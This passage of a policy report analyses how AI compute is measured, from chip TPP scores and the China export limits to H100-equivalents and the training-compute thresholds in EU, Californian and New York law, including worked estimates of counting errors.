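The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as another example, has a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1% under the limit, and a bandwidth of 6,000. The B300 exceeds both limits. A chip made from one of the B300's two dies would score 18,000 in FP8 but 28,000 in FP4, so taking the highest score would disqualify it. To qualify, the chip would also need to have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

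Under the bandwidth limit, a maker can no longer use the H20's approach of offsetting less arithmetic with unlimited memory speed and still get an individual review, at least for chips above the older thresholds. The limit counts bandwidth to all of a chip's working memory, inside or outside the package. Under a separate rule, high-bandwidth memory sold on its own needs a licence for China if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

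The January rule also caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at half of what US customers have received, measured in total TPP. For a single product, this is the same as counting chips. Before export, an independent US laboratory must confirm each shipment's specifications by testing a sample.

The November rule measures whole datacentres in TPP. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a datacentre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under arms embargoes. Before the rule, renting out computing power did not count as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces that position to a 2009 BIS opinion.

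The limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to 758 H100s or 214 B300s. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 758 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the limit is low for training a leading model. It is stricter for users of B300s because the rule counts the chip's FP4 speed. At 8-bit precision, 214 B300s have 36% less computing power than 758 H100s.

The abandoned diffusion rule used TPP similarly. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes an exception that let exporters send a customer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s or 480 B300s.

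### How large the performance gap is

Del Sozzo and colleagues use TPP to estimate how far export controls hold back the countries they target. They divide the TPP of the B300, the best chip available in the United States, by that of the best chip Nvidia could export. The ratio was 23.6 when that chip was the H20 and fell to 3.54 with the H200.

Both estimates use the B300's FP4 score of 56,000. This is the right score under the regulations, but neither the H20 nor the H200 has FP4 hardware, and the B300 is unusually fast in that format. Other measures give smaller gaps:

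| Measure | B300 compared with H20 | B300 compared with H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest TPP | 23.6 | 3.5 |
| 8-bit TPP | 15 | 2.3 |
| Highest TPP per dollar | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 8-bit TPP per dollar | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 | 1.7 |

For training, the 8-bit gaps are more realistic, because moving from FP8 to FP4 speeds up training much less than it raises peak speed. FP4 is more useful for running models, but memory often matters more than arithmetic speed. The B300's advantage over the H20 for serving chatbots was therefore much smaller than the 23.6-fold gap.

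The per-dollar gaps are smaller because a B300 costs about 4.6 times as much as an H20. A buyer with a fixed budget can make up part of the difference by buying more H20s, although more chips need more electricity, space and connections. The 8-bit per-dollar gaps are scaled down from Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures.

The format also affects how fast the gap grows. From the H100 in 2022 to the B300 in 2025, Nvidia's highest TPP rose 52% a year, but its 8-bit TPP rose only 31%. If the export limit stays where it is and these rates continue, the gap will double every 1.6 years measured by highest TPP and every 2.5 years measured by 8-bit TPP. Two chips are too few for a reliable trend, but officials who review the limit on a schedule would choose different intervals depending on which measure they used.

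Del Sozzo and colleagues also find a 3.54-fold gap under the 2022 rule, because the H800, which was exportable then, had the same TPP as the H200. That figure compares a chip allowed under the 2022 rule with a 2025 chip. When the H800 went on sale, the best chip in the United States was the H100, and the gap in TPP was zero. A gap measured only in TPP doesn't reflect restrictions on links between chips.

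Del Sozzo and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates leave out chips from other countries, and they describe the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C. The 910C reaches roughly 780 TFLOP/s in 16-bit formats, for a TPP of about 12,500. Even when the H20 was the best chip Nvidia could sell to a Chinese company, one that could get a 910C was therefore behind the B300 by a factor of 4.5 in highest TPP, or 2.9 in 8-bit TPP. But Huawei's production capacity was only 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025, so few companies could replace Nvidia's chips completely. For China as a whole, the number of chips probably matters more than the speed of the best one.

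### H100-equivalents

Proposals for international agreements on AI face a similar measurement problem, because they need to limit or monitor collections of many different chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals and notes that a limit can be set as a total number of operations (FLOP), a speed (FLOP/s) or a TPP score.

A limit in FLOP/s needs to specify a number format. If an agreement allowed each facility 10^20 FLOP/s without naming a format, the limit could be about 7,100 B300s measured in FP4, 22,000 in FP8 or 44,000 in a 16-bit format. TPP narrows this range by adjusting for bit width.

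Another common solution is to convert every chip to H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI does using peak 8-bit speed. This unit is easier to picture than 10^20 FLOP/s, but the result depends on the kind of performance. These are the conversion factors by three measures:

| Chip | Highest TPP | 8-bit speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
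| MI325X | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| B300 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

Comparing chips by a single factor can be misleading. A stock of 100,000 H20s is equivalent to 15,000 H100s by arithmetic speed but almost 120,000 by memory bandwidth. An inspector who used the smaller number would have a fair idea of how quickly the owner could train a model, but could underestimate the owner's capacity to run one for users by a factor of about eight. The factors also leave out memory capacity and the links between chips, which probably explain much of the GB300's outsized lead in the AgentPerf benchmark.

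Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect AI datacentres above about 10 megawatts, which they equate to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. That allows 1 kilowatt per H100, including cooling and other equipment. Newer chips do more computing per watt. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, a B300 draws about 1.1 kilowatts and an H100 draws 0.7. If the other equipment scales in proportion, 10 megawatts would power about 6,400 B300s, which are 14,000 H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed or 23,000 by highest TPP. A datacentre small enough to escape detection can hold more computing power with each generation of chips, so an agreement that relies on satellites would have to regularly revise its conversion from megawatts to H100-equivalents.

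Conversion factors also affect reported shares of computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish how they divide their computing power among different uses, after converting all their chips to one unit such as H100-equivalents. Suppose a company uses 100,000 B300s for research and 100,000 H100s to serve customers. Research gets about 70% of its computing power if a B300 counts as 2.3 H100s, and 78% if it counts as 3.5. The company could report a lower research share by choosing the smaller factor, without changing how it uses its chips. Dean and Larsen propose that companies also publish their conversion ratios, so that anyone who knew the number of chips of each type could recalculate the shares.

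## How laws count the operations used in training

Export controls rate chips by their maximum performance, while laws on AI models place extra duties on developers that use more than a set number of operations in training. The European Union, the US federal government, California and New York have each adopted such a threshold. All four texts give an exact number but leave much of the counting method unspecified.

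### The wording and status of each law

| Law | Threshold | Unit in the text | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | "floating point operations" | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | "integer or floating-point operations" | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | "integer or floating-point operations" | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | "integer or floating-point operations" | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

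Article 51(2) of the European Union's *AI Act* applies its threshold to the "cumulative amount of computation used for" a model's training. Article 3(67) defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". This definition covers every floating-point format from FP64 to FP4 and counts operations in all of them equally. Read literally, it also includes assignments, such as copying a number from one place to another, which nobody counts in practice.

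The definition leaves out integer arithmetic, so a developer that trained a model in INT8 could argue that most of the training operations don't count. A court might reject this argument, because the Act describes floating-point numbers as integers scaled by an exponent, and the integer formats used in AI usually come with a scale factor.

The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the timetable in the European Commission's guidelines, the Commission could start imposing fines on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that came into force a few days before that date, postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category.

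In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both thresholds applied until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The order also covered datacentres with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, but it did not specify a number format, which such a limit needs.

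President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Under his Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, agencies will instead test models' cyber capabilities in a classified process to decide which ones the order covers. Companies take part voluntarily (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the unit from Biden's order, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". For example, if the original run uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning makes up 20% of the total, the total is about 1.06 × 10^26, so the reinforcement learning puts the model over the threshold.

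New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test, with criteria that included more than 10^26 "computational operations" and more than $100 million spent on computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The act also covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one.

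Governor Kathy Hochul signed a rewritten version of New York's frontier AI law on 27 March 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word and drops the spending and distillation tests. The law does not cover companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

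Dropping the spending test removed a measurement problem. If H100s reach 40% of their peak speed, 10^26 operations cost about $190 million in 16-bit arithmetic and $95 million in FP8 at October 2026 rental prices. A developer's first run of that size would therefore have exceeded $100 million only in the 16-bit format.

### What the texts leave open

The US texts avoid Europe's problem with integers, but they don't define an operation, so a fused multiply-add could count as one or two. A developer that counted it as one would report 7.5 × 10^25 for a run that totals 1.5 × 10^26 under the usual count of two. The statutes also give no rule for number formats or for operations that a chip repeats to save memory.

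Officials have different powers to fill these gaps. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold and publish guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. New York's law lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services adopt regulations, which could include a counting rule.

California's officials have less power to change the rules. Legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covers, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Instead, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and may recommend changes, as the National Law Review explains. Changing a definition therefore requires a new law.

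### The rule of equal counting

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025. Under paragraph 125, "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision". The guidelines also imply that a multiply-add counts as two operations. Their worked examples use 6 operations per parameter per token and a peak of 989 TFLOP/s for the H100, and both figures include the multiplication and the addition as separate operations.

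The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends the same rule and explicitly includes integer operations. It acknowledges that the workload behind an operation may differ with precision, but argues that capability depends mainly on the total number of operations.

A study by Erben and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre also recommends equal counting. The three documents aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent recommendations would be. The study's annex builds on the Forum's guidance, and the pool of experts that produced the study also advised on the Commission's guidelines.

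California and New York have no such rule in their statutes. Developers there will probably follow the Forum's brief, since it comes from their own industry and no state regulation contradicts it.

### One run counted three ways

Suppose a developer uses H100s for a total of 50 million hours, or 1.8 × 10^11 seconds, and reaches 40% of peak speed. The total depends on the number format and on whether the count includes bit width:

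| Method | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, training in 16 bits | 1.8 × 10^11 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| Operations, training in 8 bits | 1.8 × 10^11 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.4 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Operations times bits, either format | 7.1 × 10^25 × 16, or 1.4 × 10^26 × 8 | 1.1 × 10^27 |

If a law counts all operations equally, the 16-bit run stays under a threshold of 10^26 operations and the 8-bit run exceeds it, although both use the same chips for the same time and cost the same. If lawmakers had multiplied operations by bit width, as US export controls do for chips, a threshold of 10^26 16-bit operations would have become 1.6 × 10^27, and both runs would have stayed under it.

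The two runs don't produce the same model, though. With 7.1 × 10^25 operations, a developer can train a model with 400 billion parameters on about 30 trillion tokens. With 1.4 × 10^26, it can train a model of that size on about 59 trillion. If the developer uses 8-bit arithmetic to get through the 30 trillion tokens in half the time, the count is still 7.1 × 10^25, below the threshold. Counting all operations equally therefore measures how much training the model receives, while multiplying operations by bits measures how much work the hardware does.

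The 8-bit figure also depends on FP8 doubling the speed. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Behemoth reached 20% of the FP8 peak. At that rate, 50 million hours would again give 7.1 × 10^25 operations, so the developer would gain nothing from the shorter format and would stay under the threshold.

### The argument for counting equally

The case for equal counting has three premises:

1. A model's capability depends mainly on how many operations went into training it.
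2. For a given number of operations, the number format makes little difference.
3. A legal rule should be simple to apply.

Erben and colleagues present data on 231 language models, in which models trained with more compute predicted text better. This supports the premise that more training compute makes a model more capable, but they also give evidence against it. Fine-tuning that added about 2% to one small model's compute raised its score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68%. Algorithms also keep improving, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year.

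These are good objections to compute thresholds in general, but they aren't reasons to count differently. A total that multiplies operations by bits would miss low-compute fine-tuning and better algorithms just as badly. The choice between the two methods therefore depends mostly on the premise about number formats.

Counting all operations equally, whatever their numerical format, is simpler when a developer calculates compute from the model's design. The developer then needs only the number of parameters and the amount of training data, not a record of which format each layer used. The advantage is smaller when the developer works from chip-hours, because the peak speed in the calculation has to match the format used in each phase of training, as Erben and colleagues note.

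The best argument for multiplying each operation by its bit length is that the total then tracks the cost of training. Erben and colleagues list tracking cost among the advantages of compute thresholds because it directs regulators' attention to the developers with the most resources. Counting all operations equally weakens that link, because every shorter number format that speeds up training makes the threshold cheaper to reach. But lawmakers can measure resources directly, as California and New York already do by placing their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

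Multiplying operations by their bit width would also make the law easier to avoid. Under a threshold of 1.6 × 10^27, a developer could do nearly 4 × 10^26 operations in FP4 without crossing it. If the resulting model were almost as good as one trained with the same number of operations in 16 bits, a model the law was meant to cover would fall below the threshold.

### Evidence from low-precision training

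Erben and colleagues write that a model trained in FP32 performs only marginally better than one trained in FP16 with the same number of operations. They cite no experiment for this, but other researchers have tested shorter formats.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted a formula to more than 465 training runs. They treat low precision as a loss of parameters. A model with N parameters stored in P bits performs like a slightly smaller model with

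N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

parameters, where the constant γ measures how sensitive the model is to precision. The full formula has similar factors for the intermediate results that pass through the model and for the numbers it stores about earlier tokens. On a fixed amount of training data, operations are proportional to parameters, so the ratio N_eff / N is also the share of the operations that still improve the model.

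The next table sets γ to 2.5 in every factor, a round number for illustration, not the fitted value. The last column shows the discount a law would apply if it multiplied operations by bits.

| Bits | Useful share, short weights only | Useful share, everything short | Share counted under operations times bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 8 | 96% | 88% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 51% | 25% |
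| 1 | 33% | 4% | 6% |

Counting all operations equally, whatever their bit length, always counts 100% of them. At 8 bits, this is close to the useful share, while multiplying by bit length discounts the operations far too much. When everything is in 4 bits, equal counting gives about twice the useful share and multiplying by bit length gives about half. At 1 bit, equal counting could be badly wrong.

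Kumar and colleagues also found that the best precision is about 7 or 8 bits when training compute is proportional to operations times bits. So when that product is the same, an 8-bit run produces a better model than a 16-bit one, but a law that used this measure would treat the two as equal. The study's main weakness is that its runs were tiny by current standards, with at most 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens.

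Larger runs have gone better than the illustration suggests. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek's engineers compared FP8 training with 16-bit training on smaller versions of the model. The FP8 loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia tested FP4 by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The model's loss was less than 1% higher than that of an FP8 run for most of the training, and the gap grew to slightly more than 1.5% near the end. Both versions scored 62.6% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

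A scaling law can roughly convert these losses into operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss is roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05. A 0.25% increase in loss then corresponds to about 5% fewer operations, and a 1.5% increase to about a quarter fewer (1.015^20 ≈ 1.35). Counting operations equally at every precision therefore overstates an FP8 run by very little and an FP4 run by perhaps a third, whereas multiplying each operation by its bit width would make the FP4 run's total half the FP8 run's.

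Bit width is also an imprecise guide to quality. In Nvidia's comparison on a model with 8 billion parameters, training with MXFP4, a 4-bit industry standard, took 36% more tokens to reach the same loss than training with Nvidia's own 4-bit format. The formats differ mainly in how they share scale factors among groups of numbers, which a law based on bit width would not reflect.

Nvidia's FP4 run kept some layers in 16 bits to protect accuracy. The evidence for equal counting is therefore good for the mixtures of formats developers use today, but weaker for training entirely in 4 bits.

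### BitNet

*BitNet* (Wang et al., 2023) presents the hardest case for counting all operations equally. Each weight in the model's main matrix multiplications is either +1 or −1, so the model can add or subtract instead of multiplying by the weight.

For large BitNet models, Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual 6 operations per parameter per token could fall to as little as 0.16. They derive this from energy use in a model with 30 billion parameters. Ordinary FP16 arithmetic uses 38.3 times as much energy as BitNet's (7.66 versus 0.20 in the same units), so they divide 6 by 38.3. Yet in their annex they recommend counting operations equally, whatever their precision.

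These recommendations conflict. An operation that takes a thirty-eighth of the energy is still one operation. If energy were the right measure, an FP8 operation would also have to count for less than an FP16 one, which the annex rules out. The 0.16 figure is also a problem because a footnote describes it as an estimate for running a BitNet model, while the 6 it replaces is for training one.

The main text of the study offers a better principle, which is to count the operations that the computer performs. BitNet could remove two of the usual 6 operations:

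| Step | Ordinary model | BitNet |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model forward | 1 multiplication, 1 addition | 1 addition |
| Passing errors back through the weights | 1 multiplication, 1 addition | 1 addition |
| Working out how to adjust the weights | 1 multiplication, 1 addition | 1 multiplication, 1 addition |
| Total | 6 | 4 |

Even 4 is a generous estimate. Wang and colleagues keep a high-precision copy of every weight during training and convert it to +1 or −1 when the model runs. On ordinary GPUs, the simplest way to train such a model is to use the normal matrix multiplication hardware, which performs all 6 operations.

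The choice could decide whether the EU's duties apply. At 6 operations per parameter per token, training a BitNet model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^25 operations. At 4, it takes 3.2 × 10^25. Both totals are well over the EU threshold of 10^25. At 0.16, the total is 1.3 × 10^24, about an eighth of the threshold.

An existing model's performance is also evidence against the low figure. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma et al., 2025) describes a model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens, that uses a later version of the design in which weights can also be 0. It averaged 54% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 55% for Qwen2.5 1.5B, an ordinary model of similar size trained on 18 trillion tokens.

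If operations are counted equally, the BitNet model took 4.8 × 10^22 to train and the Qwen model about 1.7 × 10^23, or 3.5 times as many. With the 0.16 figure, the Qwen model took 130 times as many. Better training data or a favourable choice of benchmarks might explain a 3.5-fold gap, but could hardly explain a 130-fold one. Results from two small models don't show how BitNet would perform at the scale of a legal threshold, but they give no reason to count its operations at a fortieth of the normal rate.

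BitNet would be a bigger problem if chip makers built hardware that trained BitNet models very cheaply, because a developer might then pass 10^26 operations on a small budget. Counting all operations equally would still be reasonable for a law about capable models, but regulators would have to evaluate many more models.

### Which operations belong to the training run

A developer also has to decide which operations to include. The European Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. For a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, which helps to identify general-purpose models, it counts only computation that contributes directly to updating the parameters. The Commission and the Forum treat particular cases as follows:

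| Operations | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calculations to save memory | Leave out | Leave out |
| Discarded versions and failed experiments | Leave out if people only learn lessons from them | Leave out discarded versions |
| Generating synthetic training data | Count, unless the data are public | No specific rule |
| Training models that are later merged | Count | Count if the developer trains the merged model further |
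| Training the "teacher" model in distillation | Leave out | No specific rule |
| Testing the finished model | Leave out | No specific rule |

Both organisations leave out recomputation because it saves memory without making the model better. The state laws have no such exception. A run that needs 8 × 10^25 operations would total 1.07 × 10^26 if the chips recalculated all the intermediate results and the developer counted the repeats.

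Synthetic data can change the total much more. The Commission counts discarded samples, so a developer that generates ten samples and keeps one must count all ten. If the generating model is as large as the one in training, each token the developer keeps takes 20 operations per parameter to generate (2 for each of the ten samples) and 6 to train on, or 26 in total. If such data make up a tenth of the training set, they raise the total for the whole run by a third.

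Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse. They argue that a company that generates its own data shouldn't face a higher count than one that buys the same data. This is fair to developers, but it is hard to reconcile with recital 111 of the AI Act, which includes synthetic data generation in cumulative training compute. The Commission's exemption for public data has a similar problem, because a developer could lower its count by publishing the data.

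Reinforcement learning raises the same issue when a model generates its own practice material. In AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing itself, choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and updating the model's parameters on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the updates would leave out more than 99% of the operations. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the games depend on the model's state at the time and are much less useful for training another model. California and New York include "reinforcement learning" in the total but don't specify whether that covers generating the practice material.

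For mixture-of-experts models, Erben and colleagues count only the parameters that each token uses. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but each token uses 37 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would overstate the total as 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold, because most of those operations never took place.

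For 2:4 sparsity, Erben and colleagues count only the operations on non-zero parameters, so a developer that estimates operations from chip-hours must use the chip's dense peak speed. Using the sparse peak speed would double the total.

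## How far a reported training total can move

Even with clear rules on what to count, a developer has to estimate its total, because developers don't normally count a training run's operations one by one. The European Commission's guidelines describe two methods, one based on the chips and the other on the model's design. Their results can agree to within a few per cent or differ by a factor of ten.

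### The two formulas

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and L is the time they run, in seconds. H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak that training achieves. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

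The architecture-based method needs no information about the chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the usual number of arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Running the model forward, passing errors back and working out how to adjust the parameters each take one multiplication and one addition. If a parameter w connects an input x to an output, and e is the error signal at that output, the three multiplications are x × w, e × w and e × x. The three additions come from adding each product to a running total.

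The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which involves no parameters. The Commission cites *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which found that this work is relatively small if a model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model) exceeds one twelfth of its input length in tokens. The Commission's footnote compares the input length with the number of parameters instead, probably by mistake. A model with a billion parameters would pass that test even with inputs of several billion tokens.

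By the paper's approximation, the extra share of work is the input length divided by 12 times the width. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so the extra work is 4% for inputs of 8,192 tokens and 67% for inputs of 131,072. Developers usually train on very long inputs only briefly, so the effect on the total is normally small.

### One wrong input at a time

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15.8 trillion tokens. It uses 10,000 H100s for 2.4 million seconds, or about 28 days, at 40% of their 16-bit peak. The two methods then agree:

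- Hardware: 10^4 × 2.4 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 = 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP
- Architecture: 6 × 10^11 × 1.58 × 10^13 = 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 5% below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The next table shows what the developer would report if it got one input wrong.

| Mistake | Reported total | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 × 10^25 | |
| L includes 10% extra time when the chips were idle | 1.04 × 10^25 | +10% |
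| U is assumed to be 50% | 1.19 × 10^25 | +25% |
| U includes repeated calculations | 1.27 × 10^25 | +33% |
| H is the sparse or 8-bit peak | 1.90 × 10^25 | +100% |
| D counts the dataset once, but the model read it four times | 0.24 × 10^25 | −75% |

The mistake about D can be much larger. One of the Commission's examples, Model G, was trained for 164 passes over a dataset of 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion. Using the size of the dataset as D would give less than 1% of the correct total.

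U is the hardest input to determine, because the guidelines call it "GPU utilisation" without defining the term. They exclude repeated calculations from the total, so U should be model FLOP utilisation, which counts only the operations the model requires. But monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip was running anything, which can be close to 100% while the chip reaches 40% of its peak speed.

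The Commission's examples assume a utilisation of 50%, which is higher than the 21% to 46% of 16-bit peak that developers have published for large runs. This assumption puts Model B, an image generator that took 200,000 hours on A100 chips, just above the 10^23 threshold that helps to identify general-purpose models. Its total is 1.08 × 10^23 at 50% utilisation, but would be under the threshold at any utilisation below 46%.

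### The 30% margin

The European Commission lets developers use any estimation method, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It allows this margin partly because developers may have to estimate the total before training is complete. Developers should also document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

A reported total of 0.95 × 10^25 could therefore mean a true total from 0.67 × 10^25 to 1.24 × 10^25. If the reported total is between 0.77 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^25, the model could be above or below the threshold. Two developers with identical training runs could report totals that differ by a factor of 1.86 (1.3 / 0.7) and both be within the margin.

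Few models are likely to fall in that range. If training totals were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^24 to 10^26, about 13% of them would. Training compute for leading models grows about fivefold a year, so a leading developer would pass through the range, a 1.86-fold increase, in less than five months. A small developer with a fixed budget would take about a year and a half if compute per dollar grows 49% a year.

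Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A developer that overreports by that factor is still within the margin, because the true total is 29% below the report. But one that underreports by the same factor is outside it, because the true total is 40% above the report.

When the methods disagree, Erben and colleagues propose using the harmonic mean, which for estimates a and b is 2ab / (a + b). For 0.80 × 10^25 and 1.12 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 0.93 × 10^25 and the ordinary average is 0.96 × 10^25. The harmonic mean is always closer to the smaller estimate, which is sensible if the hardware-based figure is too high because of idle time or an optimistic U, but less so if the architecture-based figure is too low because it leaves out part of the training.

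### Model H

In one example in the Commission's annex, the two methods seem to disagree by much more. Model H is a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on H100s. At 50% utilisation, the hardware-based method gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the highest total of the eight models in the annex.

This total looks implausible even without knowing which model it is. Under the other formula, a model with 1 billion parameters would need about 108 trillion training tokens to reach 6.5 × 10^23. No other model in the annex used more than 36 trillion.

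Model H is very probably Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which fits the size, chip type and number of hours. It has 1.23 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on up to 9 trillion tokens. The architecture-based method gives 6 × 1.23 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12, or 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the Commission's figure. The hardware-based method would give the same result only if utilisation were 5%.

The gap has several possible causes. Small models tend to use large chips inefficiently, because each step contains less arithmetic to keep the chips busy while they exchange data. The reported hours may also include restarts, failed attempts and later stages of training. Meta's larger models fit both explanations. Its published hours for Llama 3.1 imply a utilisation of about 14% for the version with 8 billion parameters and about a third for the version with 405 billion.

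Distillation is another possible explanation. Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B partly to imitate the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Running the 8-billion-parameter teacher on all 9 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, twice as much as training the small model. But counting that compute would still leave a threefold gap, and Meta appears to list the hours for generating the teachers' outputs separately.

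The architecture-based figure is probably closer to the compute that went into the small model itself, because the sizes of the model and its training data are known, while the 50% is only an assumption. The harmonic mean of the two estimates is 1.2 × 10^23, just above the threshold for general-purpose models, but there is no more reason to believe it than either estimate.

The total could rise again because, when the Commission assesses systemic risk, it also counts the training behind any existing weights that a developer starts from. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, whose training took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Including that training brings the smaller model's total to about 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP, 12 times its own training compute. This is still far below 10^25, but the same rule could put a small model cut from a very large one above that level.

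The error does little to weaken the case for the Commission's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. The annex's other seven models range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 3.7 × 10^23, so the threshold would still be reasonable without Model H.

### Thomson

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, August 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The compute total calculated from measured utilisation was about 2.2 times the total from assuming 30% utilisation throughout. If both totals use the same peak speed, average utilisation was about 66%. This is well above the figures for other large runs, so it may partly reflect a broader definition of utilisation, such as one that includes repeated calculations.

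The final training run lasted three weeks, and the team never had more than 368 B200 chips. At 30% of their 16-bit peak, those chips could have performed at most 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. Multiplying by 2.2 gives 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

The difference could matter under the EU rules for companies that modify other developers' models. A company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion parameters per token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, its training compute is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the threshold is 1.2 × 10^24. Thomson's final run would then reach 36% of the threshold at the assumed utilisation and 79% at the measured one. A run 30% longer would cross the threshold at the measured utilisation but reach only 47% of it at the assumed one.

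### The American dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

Errors of 40% or even 100% are small compared with the gap between the thresholds that American policymakers were debating in late 2026. Anthropic had supported California's 10^26 threshold as a starting point, but in June 2026 it began recommending 10^25 for models from large developers. In October the press obtained a draft federal bill written by Anthropic. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft put its existing proposals into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

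David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. In a 17 October post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He repeated the objection on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, and that smaller companies would find it harder to absorb the cost of complying.

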